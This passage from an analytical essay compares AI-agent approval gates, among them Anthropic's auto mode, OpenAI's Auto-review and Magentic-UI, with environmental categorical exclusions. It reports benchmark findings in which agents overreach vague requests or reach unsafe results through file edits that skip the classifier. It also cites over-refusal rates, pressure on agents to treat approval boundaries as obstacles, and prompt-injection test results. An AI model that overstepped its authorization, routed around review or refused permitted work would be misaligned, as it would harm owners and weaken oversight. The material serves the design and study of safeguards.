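| Quick filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check handles only actions that the quick filter flagged. It can release them, but it can't block anything that the filter let through. Adding it can therefore only lower false alarms and raise misses.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The quick filter alone would block about 849 harmless actions and about nine harmful ones, so roughly one in 92 blocked actions would be harmful. Adding the slower check would reduce the blocked actions to about 40 harmless and about eight harmful, so roughly one in six would be harmful. The slower check removes about 809 false alarms but lets through, on average, one more harmful action.

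Whether that is a good trade depends on what each error costs. If the owner had to review every blocked action, at $2 each, the extra 809 false alarms would cost about $1,620. The slower check would be worthwhile unless the average harmful action caused a loss of more than about $1,560. But a false alarm in auto mode usually leads only to another attempt by the agent, which is likely to cost much less than $2, so the case for the slower check is weaker than it looks from the raw numbers.

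Using both stages lets an agent take about 5,000 harmless actions before it reaches the limit of 20 blocks, compared with about 235 with the quick, strict filter alone. A gate could get some of the benefits of both setups by using only that filter for actions that could cause large losses, such as large payments, and both stages for everything else.

These estimates come from only 52 cases. A 17 percent miss rate means about nine misses, and with so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The gate might therefore be expected to miss anywhere from one to three of the 10 harmful actions in the example. The sample may also be a little too easy, because Anthropic collected it from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward, so it contains no harmful actions that everybody overlooked.

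### Mistaking a request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history, even though the user hadn't mentioned one. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier took that as approval for the new one.

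The purchasing agent's owner might write, "Please sort out the Henderson invoice", which could mean checking it, disputing it or paying it. If the agent then proposes to pay $8,000, the classifier can detect that the payment would be hard to recover, but it also finds the owner's recent message, which mentions the invoice without authorizing payment.

Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. For a few kinds of action, a company could avoid the problem with a fixed rule outside the classifier. For instance, the gate could hold any payment over $1,000 unless the owner has named both the payee and the amount in a message. Such a rule would be too rigid for most agent actions, but payments have few enough details for software to check.

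### Newer figures

Anthropic's August post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, an approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, far more than the testers blocked.

The same post describes a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from tuning the classifier to attacks Anthropic had already seen. But on a set of attacks that Apollo kept secret, the classifier also caught about half of those it had previously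 missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Anthropic has also made it impossible for the classifier to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside.

These samples are much larger than 52, but they test a different skill. The classifier doesn't need to work out what a vague request allowed in order to recognize a planted command that is plainly dangerous. Anthropic warns against treating the 7 percent as the miss rate on real traffic. The post gives no new figure for real overeager actions, so 17 percent, with its wide range, is still the best estimate of the miss rate when an agent goes too far while trying to help.

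### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar gate called Auto-review, but it does more of the sorting with a *sandbox*, a restricted environment in which the agent can read files, edit a specified folder and run commands without internet access. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review. To go outside the sandbox, for instance to download something, the agent has to request permission, and a second agent reviews the request.

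*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

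These figures show how rarely Auto-review interrupts people, but not whether the 713 approvals were right. To test the reviewer's accuracy, Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases, in which it denied 90.3 percent of overeager actions and 99.3 percent of actions that came from several kinds of prompt injection. The 9.7 percent miss rate for overeager actions is not directly comparable with auto mode's 17 percent, because the tests used different cases and OpenAI's were synthetic.

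According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives more than Anthropic's classifier. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the text that tools returned, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. The reviewer could therefore find out where order 4471 came from, but a misleading update or a planted instruction can also reach it. OpenAI ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a denial, but this allows only one more attempt at that exact action, and the reviewer considers it again.

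Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against the same prompt injections, using 72 scenarios tried 10 times each. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap probably comes from the models. With no gate, attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time against Anthropic's models and 19.03 percent of the time against OpenAI's. Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while auto mode had almost none to stop. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

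A sandbox would separate most of the purchasing agent's harmless actions from the rest without needing a model to judge them. The agent could read and edit local files inside the sandbox, but every order, payment and email would have to cross the boundary. The owner would then rely on the reviewer for about 60 actions a day instead of 500. When too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI recommends adjusting the boundary instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

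### Magentic-UI's action guard

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, which Microsoft researchers used in an experimental agent that browses the web and handles files. The developer labels each type of action in advance as always, never or possibly irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the agent must ask the user first. Scrolling down a page never is, so the agent does it freely. Clicking a button might be, so a language model assesses each click to determine whether the agent should ask.

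The middle label is a good idea because the same type of action can be trivial or serious. A click might open a menu or place a $4,000 order for steel. The model evaluates only the cases where the type of action isn't enough to decide whether approval is needed, much as an environmental assessment handles projects whose effects are unclear.

Mozannar and colleagues mainly screen actions for how bad a mistake could be, while Anthropic and OpenAI also consider what the user authorized. The guard built by Mozannar and colleagues would therefore ask for approval of an upload even if the user had just requested it in detail. It may ask too often, but it is less prone to the mistake that causes most of auto mode's misses, because it wouldn't treat a vague request as permission for an irreversible upload. It also leaves the decision to the user, who usually knows what they meant.

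### Three tests by outside researchers

Most error rates for auto mode and Auto-review come from the companies that make them. Outside researchers have also tested gates and agents, and their results at first seem to contradict each other.

In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) found that models are too cautious. They wrote 106 scenarios about work in finance, medicine, law, software and other fields, many of them based on public incidents. In each scenario, a model receives the user's request, the action an agent proposes and the available evidence, then decides whether the action should proceed or wait. The right answer was to proceed in 56 scenarios and to wait in 50. They tested 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, each five times per scenario. By majority vote, the models wrongly held 28.1 percent of the actions that should have proceeded and wrongly allowed 1.0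 percent of those that should have waited.

Many of the errors came from scenarios that resemble a scandal but lack the feature that made it scandalous. In one scenario, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review has called unlawful. The notices were correctly held in all 30 conditions. In the permissible counterpart, the agent is about to send one notice for 2,840 Australian dollars, after signed checks have confirmed the legal basis and the person's records. That notice was wrongly held in 24 of the 30 conditions. More reasoning did not reliably help. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly held 14.3 percent of permissible actions with minimal reasoning and 30.4 percent with high reasoning.

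The exact rates depend on who decides the right answers. Three human raters agreed with the official answers 87.7 percent of the time, and using their majority view instead would change the results to 41.1 percent wrongly held and 0.36 percent wrongly allowed. Models err toward holding under either set of answers, but this could be because the permissible scenarios were harder than the others. Most of them include something alarming that the evidence has already resolved. The 28.1 percent figure is also not a forecast for an agent's ordinary work.

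*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary evidence from AmPermBench. The researchers ran Claude Code's real auto mode on 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. They varied how specific the request was, how many things it seemed to cover and how much damage a mistake could do. For each request, they had a list of the items that the user's words authorized the agent to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode let through 115 of the unsafe actions, or 81.0 percent.

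Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or removing a stored file, it edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored items instead. It did this because the edit worked, not to escape review. The classifier missed 70.3 percent of the unsafe actions among the 160 that did reach it, and blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones. The gate raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7 to 32.8 percent.

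The researchers made file edits unusually powerful by putting those records inside the project folder. The purchasing agent's supplier files are also in the project folder, so auto mode would let it change a supplier's bank account number without review. A company that uses auto mode for something other than software should move records like these out of the folder or add a separate check for them.

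In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used UnderSpecBench to test five combinations of model and agent software with no approval gate. The benchmark has 69 software operations tasks, each worded 32 ways, for 2,208 requests. In runs where the agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the time, depending on the combination. Across all runs, including those where it did nothing, the range was 27.0 to 46.3 percent.

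An unclear target reduced accuracy the most. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9 percent were fully correct when the request identified exactly one item, compared with only 8.6 percent when it used a phrase such as "the old one" that could refer to several. Vagueness about what to do reduced accuracy less, provided the agent could tell which item the user meant.

### Why the results differ

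The three tests differ most in how clear the authorization is. Serdar and Mertayak supply evidence that settles whether the agent may act, so a model that holds the action is usually too cautious. In both of their tests, Ji and colleagues deliberately leave the authorization unclear and put permitted and forbidden items next to each other. A gate can therefore be too strict when the evidence is good and too lax when the user's intent is unclear. This fits Anthropic's account of its own misses, in which the classifier usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had permitted the action.

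Clarity is probably only part of the explanation. SteerBench-Work tests models on a written description, while AmPermBench tests a real product in which some actions skip the classifier. In AmPermBench, Ji and colleagues also found no clear relation between how specific the request was and how often auto mode missed unsafe actions. Auto mode even missed more of them when the request named a single item (94.4 percent) than when it covered a wide range (77.6 percent), although the mix of tasks may account for some of that difference. A command that cancels one wrong job looks routine and is less suspicious than one that cancels four at once.

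A cleaner test would keep the action the same and change only the permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) does this with a benchmark called *AuthorizationPairs*, which places an identical request in four situations, some that allow it and some that forbid it. The benchmark also varies how permission is given. For example, a manager may grant it directly, or a colleague may hand over a task that already has it. A reviewer might recognize one kind of permission but not the other.

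The wording of a test can also make it too easy. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which covers 500 harmless requests to four agent products, points out that when a prompt lists what the agent may do, the agent only has to match its action to the list, so the test no longer shows whether it can infer the limits. Although this is a flaw when measuring judgment, it gives owners an easy way to reduce mistakes. For example, "Pay invoice 2281 from Henderson, $8,000, from the main account" is easier for both the agent and the gate to handle than "sort out the Henderson invoice".

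When the owner's instruction is vague, the best response is often to ask a question. Blocking the action may stop work the owner wanted, and allowing it means guessing. "Do you want me to pay this invoice or just check it?" takes a few seconds to answer, and the answer shows whether the owner consents to the payment, which the classifier would otherwise have to infer.

### Who should classify the action

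Under CEQ's template, the agency that wants to build a road also chooses the level of review for it. The agency has an interest in choosing an exclusion, which is much quicker than an impact statement. Many people conclude that whoever wants to act shouldn't classify the act.

The argument is at least as strong for agents. Trębacz and colleagues note that training an agent to complete its task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. OpenAI therefore gave the decision to a separate reviewer with no task to finish. Even an honest agent would be a poor judge of its own action, because the misunderstanding that led to the action will also affect the rating. If the purchasing agent has confused two suppliers with similar names, it will still be confusing them when it rates the payment as routine.

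UnderSpecBench gives some direct evidence on whether agents screen their own actions well. Ji and colleagues wrote half of the requests so that a mistake would affect a shared or live system and could not be undone, and the other half so that the damage would be contained. An agent that screened itself well would act less often in the dangerous half, but the agents acted in 64.0 percent of the dangerous cases, compared with 65.5 percent of the contained ones.

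The reply is that only the actor knows enough to judge. The agency has studied the site, and the agent has read the files. A reviewer who knows less may have to either block or approve almost everything. There is good evidence for this reply too. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the command "make clean", which deletes temporary files in one folder but deletes the original code and its whole history in another, because a file in that folder defines what "clean" means. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

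Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The damage happened in 71.6 percent of the dangerous tasks with no gate, and in 62.7 percent with auto mode running a classifier model other than Anthropic's. The researchers' own reviewer, which used the same model but read the whole conversation, reduced this to 17.6 percent, but it also blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins.

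The researchers then ran each command in a sandbox, recorded what it did, and gave the same reviewer a short report of the effects. If the reviewer objected, the system restored the earlier state. The damage fell to 7.8 percent, and the reviewer blocked only 1.0 percent of the safe twins. A report of *predicted* effects also reduced the damage, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8 percent of the twins, so it needed the observed effects to approve most safe commands.

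They also tested a system that shows the agent its own file changes after each command and lets it undo them. Damage remained in 35.3 percent of the dangerous tasks. The agent had much the same information as the outside reviewer but made worse use of it. Some of the difference may come from timing, since the agent judged its changes after they had taken effect, but the result suggests that giving an agent more information isn't enough to make it a good judge of its own actions.

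The reply is right that a reviewer needs the facts, but that doesn't mean the actor should decide, because the gate can collect the facts itself. Under NEPA, a private sponsor can similarly draft the environmental study while the agency judges the result. Anthropic moved in this direction when it gave its classifier information from the computer, rather than the agent's account, about repositories and unsaved work.

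A trial run works only for effects that stay inside the sandbox, and a bank transfer can't be tried and then reversed. The gate would have to look up the facts before a payment goes through. The agent could supply the invoice number, and the gate could open the invoice, compare it with the order and check when the supplier's bank details last changed. The gate would use the agent's explanation only to find the relevant records.

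Separating the reviewer from the agent doesn't make the reviewer fully independent. In AmPermBench, the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model Anthropic had said it used for the classifier. Even with different instructions and information, two copies of one model may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. A reviewer that uses another company's model might share fewer of the agent's mistakes, and simple rules about amounts and recipients share almost none.

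An agent's own assessment is still useful when it supports more caution. If the agent reports that it isn't sure which invoice the owner meant, the gate should refer the question to the owner, whatever the classifier's result. A report that the payment is routine should not lower the level of review. But the owner can't rely on the agent to raise doubts. In UnderSpecBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a clarifying question in 38 to 45 percent of runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in less than 2 percent.

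## Clearing whole categories of action in advance

A person or classifier that reviews actions one at a time will misjudge some of them. For actions that come up often, someone can instead judge the whole category once and allow everything in it.

Federal agencies clear whole categories of action in advance with categorical exclusions, and people who run agents do it with allow rules, which let every matching action run without a prompt. An agency must first find that a category normally has no significant effect, but anyone who can open an agent's settings can write an allow rule in a few seconds without any such finding.

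A mistake in an advance approval can repeat with every action it covers. If the owner of the purchasing company carelessly approves one order to an old warehouse address, one delivery goes astray. If the owner writes a rule that allows every order under $200 and forgets to restrict the delivery address, the agent can send 15 orders a day to the old warehouse. If nobody notices the missing deliveries for two weeks, 150 orders may have gone there. Had the agent asked for approval of each order, the owner would have had 149 more chances to notice the address.

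### How an agency creates an exclusion

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) described the steps in its April 2026 guidance. The agency first writes a *substantiation record*, which contains the evidence for its finding. It sends the draft exclusion and the record to CEQ, which typically takes 30 days to review them. The agency then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and tells readers where to find the record. NEPA doesn't require the agency to ask for comments.

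Agencies often use past environmental assessments as evidence for an exclusion. If an agency has assessed many similar projects and nearly all the assessments ended in a finding of no significant impact, the next one probably will too. Data on the projects' actual effects would be better evidence, since the assessments were only predictions. CEQ counts such data as evidence but does not require anyone to collect it. An agency can also rely on published research, another agency's exclusion for similar work, or the experience of its own staff. If it relies on staff experience, the record should describe that experience and how the staff reached their conclusion.

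Under the guidance, agencies should write the exclusion in plain language and state any limits on size or place, such as less than half a square mile, less than a mile in length, or only on land already disturbed by people. The evidence should shape these limits. If the past projects that turned out to be significant have something in common, the exclusion should probably leave out projects of that kind. If earlier projects avoided harm only because crews worked at a certain time of year, the exclusion should apply only then.

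The statute requires that the actions "normally" have no significant effect, which CEQ reads as "considerably more often than not". CEQ gives no percentage, but a category in which nine out of ten projects are harmless would probably qualify. That may be tolerable for an agency, which also checks each project for unusual features, but it would be far too loose for an allow rule. The purchasing agent makes about 2,500 payments a year, so the same rate would let through about 250 harmful ones. Counting cases also ignores how bad the exceptions are. A better test is how much money the rule is likely to lose.

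Some agencies also record each use of an exclusion. WilmerHale's *US Department of Agriculture Finalizes Updated NEPA Procedures* (2026) explains that, for certain exclusions, the department's officials must write a finding that the exclusion applies and that no unusual circumstances prevent its use. An approval gate can do part of this automatically by logging which rule allowed each action. If a rule later proves faulty, the owner can list every action it cleared.

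### How much evidence the courts have wanted

Opponents of logging have sued the US Forest Service several times over its exclusions, and the results give a rough idea of how much evidence a category needs. In *Oregon Wild v. United States Forest Service* (2026), Judge Michael McShane of the federal trial court in Oregon reviewed the earlier decisions.

*Heartwood v. Forest Service* concerned an exclusion for timber harvests of up to 250,000 board feet of live trees, or up to a million board feet of salvaged wood. (A board foot is a piece of wood one foot square and one inch thick.) These limits were two and a half times and ten times the old ones. In 1999 a trial court called this a "classic example of an arbitrary decision" and declared the exclusion void. The following year the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, held that an agency can create an exclusion without first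 preparing an environmental assessment or an impact statement. It left the trial court's finding of arbitrariness in place, so the Forest Service still needed a reason for the limits it chose.

In *Colorado Wild v. Forest Service* (2006), the Tenth Circuit upheld the agency's exclusion. The agency had looked at 154 timber projects, published its findings and used them to set an acreage limit. Even if none of those projects had done significant harm, the true rate among similar projects could be as high as about 2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But that is easily low enough to support a claim about what "normally" happens.

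The Forest Service lost the next case, *Sierra Club v. Bosworth* (2007), over an exclusion for clearing the brush and trees that fuel wildfires. The Ninth Circuit objected that the agency had offered conclusions without hard data. It thought an analysis of the effects was especially important because the exclusion applied nationwide and could affect a great many acres.

To clear a category of actions in advance, an agency therefore needs more than its own assurance but less than a full environmental study. *Colorado Wild* and *Bosworth* also suggest that the evidence has to be as broad as the category, so an agency that wants to clear large projects everywhere needs some evidence about large projects in many places.

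### An exclusion with no acreage limit

The exclusion in *Oregon Wild* dates from 1992. It covers work to improve timber stands or wildlife habitat, and its examples include thinning, or cutting some trees so that the rest grow better or burn less easily. The Forest Service ruled out herbicides and more than one mile of new low-standard road but set no limit on acreage.

Forest Service staff came to rely heavily on this exclusion. *Federal judge ends oft-used exemption to environmental review for logging* (Baumhardt, 2026) cites a government audit which found that the agency had used it for nearly 2.5 million acres between 2003 and 2005. The Forest Service told Congress in 2023 that it had used its various exclusions more than 2,000 times over about five years, and this one was the most common, according to *Federal Court Applies SCOTUS Holding in Corner Post* (Kranz, 2026).

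In 2021 and 2022 the agency used the exclusion to approve three projects in the Fremont-Winema National Forest in southern Oregon. The largest covered 69,567 acres and allowed commercial thinning on 16,000 of them, slightly more than the land area of Manhattan. In commercial thinning, the agency sells the cut trees. The other two allowed thinning on up to 13,000 more acres. Three environmental groups sued the agency over the projects.

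McShane initially ruled for the government in 2023, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit agreed that all three projects fit the wording of the exclusion. The appeals court refused to add an acreage limit that the Forest Service had not written, but it asked McShane to reconsider whether the groups could still challenge the exclusion itself, 30 years after the agency created it. The Supreme Court had just decided that the six-year deadline for such a challenge begins when a rule first injures the person suing, rather than when the agency issues it. Two of the groups were in time, but Oregon Wild was too late because it had taken part in the review of another project under the same exclusion in 2006.

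On January 13, 2026, McShane set the exclusion aside. In a 1991 notice, the Forest Service had said that its experience and project monitoring showed "little potential" for soil loss, pollution or damage to sensitive resources. The agency did not identify the projects or describe what the monitoring had found. McShane saw no sign that it had considered the effects of thinning at any scale and wrote, quoting an earlier case, that a court "cannot defer to a void".

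He thought it highly unlikely that an exclusion of unlimited size would cover only harmless projects, but he did not decide that thinning 16,000 acres would do significant harm. The Forest Service could return with evidence, set a size limit or give up the exclusion.

People who write allow rules should worry most about the Ninth Circuit's earlier ruling. The judges declined to add a limit that the drafters had left out, even though NEPA's purpose might have suggested one. Pattern-matching software applies rules even more literally, so if a spending rule sets no maximum, the agent can spend any amount, whatever the author intended.

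### The government's side

The Forest Service argued that it had followed the required procedures in 1992 and had no separate duty to study commercial logging. It said the exclusion was meant to improve forests, came with conditions, and should not be judged by one activity in isolation. This answer is weak because commercial thinning was a foreseeable use of the exclusion. The text lists thinning as an example and does not restrict it to trees that will not be sold.

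The government also pointed to its check for extraordinary circumstances, which it had carried out for all three projects. McShane replied that an agency cannot clear projects of unknown effect and then rely on that check to justify the category. He seems right, because an agency can't tell which cases are unusual unless someone has looked at the usual ones.

The recent withdrawal of CEQ's regulations and the Supreme Court's recent instruction in *Seven County* to defer to agencies also favored the government. McShane accepted that he should defer to the Forest Service on which proof to offer, but held that the agency had to offer some.

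The argument with the most practical weight is about fire. The Department of Justice celebrated the 2023 ruling in *US Forest Service Wins Civil Case Supporting Forest Restoration Projects*, which describes thinning as a long-standing way to reduce fire hazard in overcrowded stands and mentions the Bootleg Fire, which burned 400,000 acres in 2021. A timber industry spokesman made a similar point in Bloomberg Law's *Ruling Shows Court’s Eagerness to Scrutinize Trump Logging Plans* (2026), arguing that stopping the projects endangers forests and nearby communities, and that it doesn't matter whether the removed trees have commercial value.

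If thinning prevents large fires, delaying it can also harm people, so demanding more evidence is not automatically the cautious choice. McShane refused to uphold the exclusion on these grounds, because the agency had erred by failing to examine environmental effects and could still approve thinning in other ways. An environmental lawyer told Bloomberg Law that she did not expect the ruling to slow logging much, since the Forest Service has dozens of other exclusions as well as emergency procedures. If she is right, the ruling will reduce fire protection less than the industry fears and protect less forest than the plaintiffs hoped.

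Other exclusions show that a size limit is workable. Congress created an exclusion in 2018 for removing hazardous fuels on up to 3,000 acres, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *NEPA — Forest Service*. The U.S. Forest Service reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs has one for forest improvement projects of less than 2,000 acres. Neither would have covered the 16,000 acres in Oregon.

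McShane canceled the approvals of the three projects but left in place existing timber contracts and other work the agency had already approved. The Forest Service had not appealed by late January, Baumhardt reported. On February 10 the government asked McShane to reconsider the remedy, either by keeping part of the exclusion or by hearing more argument about what to do with it, according to Kranz. No appeal or ruling on that motion appears in published accounts of the case, so it is unclear whether the exclusion is permanently gone.

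### Rules that allow almost any command

Agent users have been writing their own very broad exemptions from approval. Anthropic reported in its August post on auto mode that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent had a rule for an *interpreter*, such as Python or Node, which is nearly as permissive.

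Anthropic does not explain whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they cover all active users, about 97 percent of the people who wrote a rule wrote one that allows almost anything. If they cover only the people who wrote a rule, about 48 percent of them did, which still means that about 24 percent of all users had removed most of the protection that prompts for shell commands provide. The share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks.

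An interpreter rule allows more than it appears to. The pattern "python:*" matches any command that begins with the word "python", and such a command runs whatever program is named next. Somebody who writes the rule so that the agent can run a sales report has also allowed a program that deletes the sales records or sends them to a stranger. The Forest Service made much the same mistake in 1992, when it described an activity but put almost no limit on how much of it could happen.

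Users clear whole categories of action in advance because the prompts are a nuisance. A programmer may run Python a hundred times a day, nearly always harmlessly. Many people go further than writing rules. Anthropic found that 25 percent of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62 percent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That click turns a single approval into a standing permission based on one case.

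Auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because a command that matches an allow rule never reaches the classifier. If a rule allowed Python commands, the agent could put almost any action inside a Python program and avoid review. The settings file stays unchanged, and the suspended rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Narrower rules stay in force, but "narrower" refers only to what code the agent can run. Suppose the purchasing company has a program called "pay-invoice", and the owner writes a rule allowing every command that begins with that name. The program can only pay invoices, so the rule does not let the agent run arbitrary code, and auto mode would presumably keep it in force. The agent could then pay $40,000 to anyone without review. Anthropic can recognize in advance that a rule for Python is dangerous, but it cannot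 know how much a particular company can afford to lose, so the owner has to write that limit.

### A bad rule and a good one

A bad rule for the purchasing agent might be "Pay suppliers' invoices for routine office needs without asking." This restricts the agent less than it seems to, because "routine" and "needs" describe a purpose, and the agent would usually decide whether a purchase served it. The rule sets no maximum amount. It also does not define who counts as a supplier, so if the agent can edit the supplier files, it can add one.

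A better rule would let the gate pay an invoice without a prompt only if:

- the money goes to one of 12 bank accounts on a list that the agent cannot edit;
- the invoice is for $300 or less and matches both an order and a delivery record;
- the payment does not bring the week's total under this rule above $2,000;
- the owner wrote or renewed the rule within the last six months.

Software can check each of these conditions without interpreting anyone's intentions. The list contains account numbers because a thief can easily send an invoice under a real supplier's name. The $300 limit caps the loss from a single mistake, and the weekly limit caps the total loss if the mistake repeats. Suppose six of the agent's ten daily payments fit the rule. An error in the rule could then cost the company up to $9,000 in a five-day week without the weekly limit, but at most $2,000 with it.

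The expiry date is there because rules can stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. The Forest Service was still using its 1992 exclusion 30 years later, on projects the agency may not have foreseen when it wrote the rule. A company's rules can go out of date sooner, because its suppliers, its prices and the models that run its agents change faster than forests do.

### How many past payments are enough

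The owner can use the earlier prompting rule to work out how much evidence the better rule needs. Leaving aside wrongful refusals, the owner can stop asking once *p*, the chance that a payment is wrong, is below *c ÷ (r × L)*, where *c* is the cost of asking, *r* is the share of wrong payments the reviewer catches, and *L* is the loss from a wrong payment.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, but a record of past payments puts a ceiling on it. If the company has made *n* payments of this kind without an error, then *p* is at most about *3 ÷ n*, at 95 percent confidence. Putting the two together, the number of payments the owner needs is about:

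**n = 3 × r × L ÷ c**

With a $300 limit, a $2 prompt and a reviewer who catches everything, the answer is 450. At six payments a day, that takes 75 working days, or 15 weeks. The number rises in proportion to the amount at stake:

| Most that one payment could lose | Payments without an error needed |
|---|---|
| $20 | 30 |
| $100 | 150 |
| $300 | 450 |
| $10,000 | 15,000 |

The owner can collect the record by running the rule silently for 15 weeks. The gate still requires the owner's approval for every payment, but also logs which ones the rule would have allowed. The owner then compares those payments with the orders, the deliveries and the suppliers' later statements. A list of approved payments is not enough, since the owner may have approved some without looking.

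A single error in the record would raise the requirement from 450 payments to about 710. But the owner should look at the error before waiting for more data. If it involved the one supplier that bills in euros, for example, taking that supplier off the list may help more than waiting for another 260 payments. CEQ advises agencies to do the same when the exceptions in their old assessments share a feature.

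The formula assumes that future payments will resemble past ones, so 450 payments of about $40 each would be poor evidence for a rule that allows payments of $300. The Forest Service might have had a similar problem in 1992 even with good records, if most of its thinning projects were small. The formula also treats errors as independent, but a new version of the agent could start making the same mistake every day. No number of past payments rules that out, which is the main reason to keep the weekly limit however good the record looks.

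### Does requiring evidence defeat the purpose?

Categories are meant to avoid the need to study every case. Critics object that if an agency has to study the category instead, it has only moved the work, and has also written a document for its opponents to attack in court. Baumhardt reports that the Forest Service defended its exclusion partly by saying that it avoids the lawsuits that often follow longer reviews. When the USDA, which includes the Forest Service, took comments on its revised rules in 2025, people who build infrastructure, energy and timber projects complained about years of burdensome analysis and delay. The owner of a small company could object even more strongly to studying a category of agent actions before allowing it, because the allow rule was supposed to save time.

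Whether clearing a category in advance is worthwhile depends largely on how the one-time cost of assembling the record compares with the daily savings. Suppose assembling the record for the $300 rule takes the owner a full day, which costs $480 at $60 an hour. The rule then saves six prompts a day at $2 each, or $12, so it recovers that cost in 40 working days. Over its six-month life, about 125 working days, it saves $1,500.

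The objection is correct for rare actions. If the agent renews one software license a month, a rule for renewals would save $12 in six months, which doesn't justify spending a day gathering evidence. But when an action is this rare, the owner should answer the six prompts rather than clear the category without evidence.

Contrary to the objection, categories also differ in how much evidence they need. CEQ asks for a record in proportion to the likely effects, so a brief discussion may be enough for actions whose effects are inherently negligible. Likewise, a rule that lets the agent read its own stock spreadsheet needs a sentence of explanation, and a rule for $20 payments needs about a week of records. An owner who has no time for research can usually set a lower limit instead. If a rule caps total spending at $50 a month, the company risks less than an hour of research would cost.

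A new agent is a harder case because it has no record, and waiting 15 weeks for one may be expensive if late payments bring penalties. The owner can start with a $20 limit, which needs a record of 30 payments, and raise it as the record grows to include larger payments. CEQ likewise allows experience with an exclusion to justify loosening its limits later.

The owner could also borrow rules from others. Agencies may adopt each other's exclusions after consulting the agency that wrote them, and an agency that models a new exclusion on another agency's should either copy the original limits or explain why it doesn't need them. A company could copy another company's payment rule, but the evidence for it would be weaker, since the two may have different suppliers and face different kinds of fraud. Whoever copies a rule also needs a way to learn if its author drops it. Under CEQ's guidance, an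 agency can keep using a borrowed exclusion after the original agency removes it if the reasons for it are still valid, so someone has to check them.

Some companies have stopped maintaining such lists. According to Anthropic, Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees and no longer depends on hand-written lists of permitted commands. For programming, this may well be an improvement, because many of the hand-written rules allowed any Python program. But the company now needs to know how often the classifier is wrong, and the best figure for overeager actions still comes from 52 cases. For payments, a fixed rule is more predictable, because software can compare an amount and an account number with a list and get the same answer every time.

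## When an action in a cleared category needs review after all

Occasionally, a project that fits a categorical exclusion is unusual. The agency must therefore check whether the project fits the category, and then whether it involves an *extraordinary circumstance*, a feature that may make significant harm likely in this case.

Suppose a crew wants to repair a mile of trail in a national forest. The work fits a category for routine maintenance, and on most trails it would harm nothing. But if the trail runs past the nests of an endangered bird, a week of chainsaw noise in May could drive the birds away. Nobody would find this danger by reading the category's description, because the crew, the tools and the repair are the same as anywhere else.

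Most allow rules for agents check only whether an action fits a cleared category. An approval gate also needs a separate check for circumstances that make a particular action in that category need human review.

### What to look for

The Forest Service's former rule, which Casemine reproduces, gave staff a list that included flood plains, wetlands, municipal watersheds, wilderness, roadless areas, research areas, Native American religious and cultural sites, and archaeological sites. A ranger who planned to thin trees would check whether any of these lay in the affected area.

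The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has since replaced that rule with one for the whole department. The list in USDA's *Categorical exclusions and findings of applicability and no extraordinary circumstance* includes many of the same resources and adds vital sources of drinking water, but officials no longer have to use it. The official in charge of a project has "sole discretion" over which resources to consider. Members of the public objected to those words, but USDA kept them and added that a review by specialists from several fields would inform the choice.

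### When the ranger finds a wetland

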